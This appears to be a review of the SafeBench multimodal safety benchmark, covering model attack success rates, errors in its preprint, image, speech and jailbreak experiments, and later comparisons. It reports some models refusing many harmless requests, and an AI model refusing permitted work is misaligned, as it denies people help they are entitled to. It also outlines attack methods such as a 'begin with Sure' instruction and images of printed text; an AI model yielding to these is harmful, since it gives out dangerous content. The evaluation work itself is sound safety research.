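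This gives a better reason for choosing the jurors, but it worsens the overlap between jurors and tested models, because all five jurors are among the nine models tested. Yan and colleagues argue that jurors can still judge their own answers because the weights limit each model's influence. But the weights reflect accuracy on other text, and a model can be accurate there and still judge its own answers too leniently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest average risk scores in the test. They may be the safest models, but their scores may also be low because each helped judge its own answers.

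## What the tests found

### Scores of the 2024 models

Ying and colleagues tested 21 multimodal models, all at their default settings. Six were commercial, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 15 were open models with roughly 2 to 26 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced most of them, so these 2024 scores are not a guide to current products.

The commercial models had an average ASR of about 2%, and the open ones about 28%. Seven of the 21 scored as follows.

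| Model | Type | ASR | SRI | Category with the highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Commercial | 0.7% | 99.3 | Cybersecurity (3.8%) |
| Phi-3-Vision | Open | 1.2% | 98.7 | Illegal activities (4.2%) |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 3.4% | 96.1 | Cybersecurity (17.0%) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Open | 10.4% | 90.3 | Cybersecurity (24.8%) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open | 36.4% | 71.8 | Violence (66.5%) |
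| CogVLM | Open | 47.1% | 69.9 | Violence (75.0%) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Open | 55.1% | 58.0 | Violence (83.5%) |

ASR differed widely among the open models. Phi-3-Vision, a Microsoft model with only 4.2 billion parameters, had a lower ASR than four of the six commercial models. Ying and colleagues credit its high-quality training data, but they ran no experiment to test this. The model may also decline more requests of every kind, but SafeBench has no harmless questions that could be used to check.

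Each overall score is the unweighted average of eight category scores, although the categories contain between 200 and 500 query pairs. This matters for GPT-4o, whose category scores imply 92 unsafe answers out of 2,300 (4.0%), 68 of them about cybersecurity. Its score therefore depends mostly on one topic, and on how the jury distinguishes explaining an attack from helping with one.

Across all 21 models, cybersecurity had the highest average ASR (33.0%), followed by violence (32.4%) and illegal activities (25.1%). Consultation had the lowest, at 7.4%. This is surprising because LLaVA-1.5 failed most of the questions on legal, financial and health advice in MM-SafetyBench, whereas the three LLaVA-1.6 models in SafeBench had an ASR of only 5% to 15% on consultation. SafeBench's definition of the category discourages professional advice, but the jurors apparently did not count most ordinary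 advice as unsafe.

### Errors in the preprint

In several places, the text of the preprint contradicts its own table of results.

| Subject | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Least safe open model | ShareGPT4V (ASR 38.8%) | Qwen2-VL-2B (ASR 55.1%) |
| Safest open model | Phi-3.5-Vision (SRI 96.7) | Phi-3-Vision (SRI 98.7) |
| Highest ASR on consultation | 0.3% | 27.7% |
| Average ASR on confidential information | 32.4% | 23.1% |

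ShareGPT4V is fourth from the bottom, and the 32.4% is for violence. The table also seems to contain a mistake, since CogVLM's eight SRI scores average 64.0 but its overall score is 69.9, the same as ShareGPT4V's. These errors don't change the overall findings, but anyone who quotes the text alone will name the wrong models as the best and worst.

### Does safety improve with ability and size?

Ying and colleagues conclude that more capable open models are often less safe. The ASR rose from 1.2% for Phi-3-Vision to 3.7% for the newer Phi-3.5-Vision, and from 10.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat to 36.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B. It also rose with general ability across three models from different developers, from 12.2% for GLM-4V-9B to 30.5% for MiniCPM-V 2.6 and 36.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The ability ranking comes from published comparisons that they cite.

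The commercial models showed no consistent link between capability and safety, though a handful of comparisons can't establish a general rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable and slightly safer than Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o was more capable but less safe than GPT-4o mini.

For size, the researchers compared models within the same family, using MiniBench.

| Model | Parameters | ASR on MiniBench | ASR on the full test |
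|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 2 billion | 43.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7 billion | 25.8% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 7 billion | 31.7% | 40.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 13 billion | 15.0% | 21.7% |

In each family, the larger model was much safer on both MiniBench and the full test. All four models scored 7 to 12 points lower on MiniBench, probably because its ten sub-categories happen to be easier. MiniBench scores can therefore be usefully compared with each other within an experiment, but not with full-test scores.

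Two families are also too few to show that size itself improves safety. *USB* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five families on its own new test. The larger model gave more safe answers in four of them, by between 1 and 21 points. The exception was Qwen2-VL, one of the two families in the SafeBench experiment, where the 72-billion-parameter version gave 39.8% safe answers and the 7-billion-parameter version gave 42.1%. Size may help up to a point, but differences in training can outweigh it.

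### The effect of the image

To isolate the effect of the image, Ying and colleagues kept MiniBench's text questions the same and paired them with six kinds of image:

- a solid black image
- a solid white image
- random coloured noise
- an unrelated picture, such as a medical image with a question about physical harm
- a picture that Stable Diffusion 3 made from the question's keywords
- the original MiniBench picture, made from the whole question

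The MiniBench pictures led to the most unsafe answers. In one example, the researchers asked a LLaVA model to explain how to create ransomware, and it described methods only when given the MiniBench picture. This supports their decision to illustrate whole questions instead of keywords.

The four unrelated images affected the models differently. MiniCPM-V 2.6 and ShareGPT4V each had similar SRI scores across all four, while three other models' scores varied considerably. The black image drew the most unsafe answers of the four from CogVLM but the fewest from LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, so a blank image is not a neutral baseline. The experiment had no text-only condition, so it shows that some images are riskier than others, but not how much risk an image adds to the text.

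SafeBench leaves out images of printed words, the most effective method in MM-SafetyBench. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, a later paper by Ying and other colleagues, compared these images with pictures that illustrate the request. It drew on SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench to test the open model DeepSeek-VL2 with 750 image-text pairs of each kind. Images of printed words had an attack success rate about 20 percentage points higher on average. The highest rates were 40% for economic harm and 38% for fraud.

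The pictures seldom led to unsafe answers, and even in some of the worst categories only 4% to 6% of answers were unsafe. But DeepSeek-VL2 often responded with meaningless strings of repeated words or symbols, which the judges counted as safe, so the low rates partly reflect a failure to understand the pictures. The researchers used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B as judges instead of SafeBench's jury, so these rates cannot be compared with the scores of the 21 models.

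### Multimodal models and their backbones

Ying and colleagues also compared multimodal models with their text-only backbones, in six groups that each had one backbone and one or two multimodal models. In every group except Yi, the multimodal models had a higher ASR than the backbone. Four of the six backbones had an ASR close to zero in all categories. The exceptions were Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which had weaker safety training.

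Two things could explain why the multimodal models gave more unsafe answers than their backbones. Connecting an image encoder and training the combined model may weaken the backbone's tendency to refuse, or the training may leave that tendency intact and the image may bypass it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the backbones received only text while the multimodal models received text and an image. Giving the multimodal models the same questions without images would help. If they still gave more unsafe answers than their backbones, the training would be at least part of the cause.

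The backbone alone does not determine a multimodal model's safety. Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 share the backbone Qwen2-7B, but MiniCPM-V 2.6 was safer. The older backbone Qwen-7B was less safe than Qwen2-7B, yet the multimodal model built on it was safer than Qwen2-VL-7B. Some part of how developers build and train the multimodal model must therefore also matter, but the comparison does not identify which part.

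### Speech and jailbreaks

Ying and colleagues also tested three models that accept speech, using 500 questions in a male and a female voice.

| Model and input | ASR, male voice | ASR, female voice |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni, speech | 31.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen-Audio, speech | 29.4% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech and text | 58.2% | 58.0% |

The voice made little difference. The preprint reports a gap of no more than 2 points, but Qwen2-Audio's was 3. Gaps in single sub-categories reached 12 points, though that is only six answers out of 50, and neither voice was consistently riskier. With speech alone, Qwen2-Audio was much safer than the older Qwen-Audio, whereas the newer Qwen image model was less safe than its predecessor.

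The largest change came when the researchers added text to the speech, which raised Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate to about 58%. They take this as evidence that combining kinds of input creates serious weaknesses. But the added text was an instruction to answer the questions and begin with "Sure", which they chose to strengthen the attack. Such an instruction could have the same effect on a text-only model. To test the effect of the second input itself, the researchers would need to add neutral text or include the instruction in the speech.

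Known attack methods also raised the ASR of three open models on MiniBench to between 46% and 70%. The size of the increase is uncertain because the baseline column, though labelled MiniBench, repeats the models' averages on the full test. All nine attack scores are even-numbered whole percentages, which suggests that each was calculated from 50 answers instead of MiniBench's 500.

### The journal version and an independent re-test

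The January 2026 journal version covers 18 open models and six commercial ones, which is three more open models than the preprint and the same number of commercial ones. Its abstract gives no scores but repeats the preprint's general conclusions about widespread safety problems and the influence of image quality and model size. The project's website covers only the preprint's 21 models.

Zheng and colleagues put SafeBench's questions to ten models, four commercial and six open, as part of a comparison of 12 older safety tests. On average, 75.7% of the answers were safe and 24.3% were unsafe. The average ASR of the original 21 models was 20.8%, but that group had a different share of commercial models. With Zheng and colleagues' mix, Ying and colleagues' averages for commercial and open models would give an ASR of about 18%.

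The re-test found somewhat more unsafe answers than the original results suggest. The choice of models may explain this, since only some of them were in the original test. Zheng and colleagues also judged the answers differently, using GPT-4o alone with the method from VLSBench, which counts an answer as safe only if the model refuses or warns the user. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 82% of 1,000 answers in a check on their own test, but they did not check it separately on SafeBench. GPT-4o was also one of the ten models tested, so it judged its own answers.

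Of the 12 tests, SafeBench drew the fourth-highest share of unsafe answers. VLSBench was the hardest, with 56.0% of answers safe. JailBreakV (67.5%) was also harder than SafeBench, and MM-SafetyBench (82.3%) was easier. Zhu and colleagues had found SafeBench's questions the least effective of the five sets they compared. How hard SafeBench appears therefore depends on the other tests, the models and the judge.

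Zheng and colleagues also measured how broad each test is. They defined 61 kinds of risk and four types of input, based on whether the text and the image are each risky or harmless on their own. This gives 244 combinations, such as harmless text with a risky image of malware. A test covers a combination adequately if it has at least 20 examples of it.

SafeBench covers 6.1% of the combinations, or about 15. JailBreakV covers the most of any single older test, at 30.7%, and all the older tests together cover 59.8%. SafeBench's figure is low largely because its questions are harmful as text, which leaves out almost all of the two types of input with harmless text, and because its 23 sub-categories are broader than the 61 kinds of risk. The figure also depends on how Zheng and colleagues divide up risks. For example, they exclude political topics, so SafeBench's questions on political opinions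 don't count. *CSR-Bench* (2026), another newer test with 61 categories, lists SafeBench as a test that measures neither the understanding of text and image together nor over-refusal.

### Results for newer models

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* that it remains unclear whether models' safety has kept up with their abilities, partly because researchers test them in fragmented ways.

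Zheng and colleagues compared models across generations using their test, USB, which combines selected questions from older tests with new ones. They added several newer models in April 2026. They also measured over-refusal with about 300 harmless requests from MOSSBench. Many of these include an image that could cause a needless refusal, such as a toy gun shown with a request for children's game ideas.

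| Model | Safe answers on USB | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 82.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.6% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 6.4% |

These results are separate from the older SafeBench scores but help put them in context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best SafeBench score of the 21 models, and its second version refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Its high SafeBench score may therefore partly reflect general caution. GPT-4o also did well on SafeBench but refused far fewer harmless requests, so this explanation does not apply to every high scorer.

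Claude Sonnet 4 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both measures. Qwen3.6-Plus also gave safe answers far more often than the earlier Qwen-VL-Max, which did so only 39.9% of the time. The decline in safety that Ying and colleagues saw between generations of Qwen models therefore did not continue.

GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the choice of questions. It gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of SafeBench's questions but to 42.7% of USB's. Zheng and colleagues kept only questions that had drawn a harmful answer from at least one of 12 open models, which makes USB harder. About half of USB's questions also have harmless text, so a model must look at the image, or combine it with the text, to notice the danger.

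On public safety, the largest of USB's three main categories, GPT-4o gave safe answers to 87% of the questions with risky text. This fell to 48% when only the image was risky, and to 26% when the text and image were each harmless but became dangerous together. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern, with about 86%, 54% and 35%. Almost all of SafeBench's questions have risky text, so a model could score well on SafeBench and still be unsafe in the other two situations.

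Automatic judges have similar trouble. Zheng and colleagues compared the classifier Llama Guard 4 with human labels and found that it caught 43% of the unsafe cases when the text was openly risky, but only 7% when the text and image were harmless separately and dangerous together. Adding such questions to SafeBench would therefore require better judges than its text-only jury.
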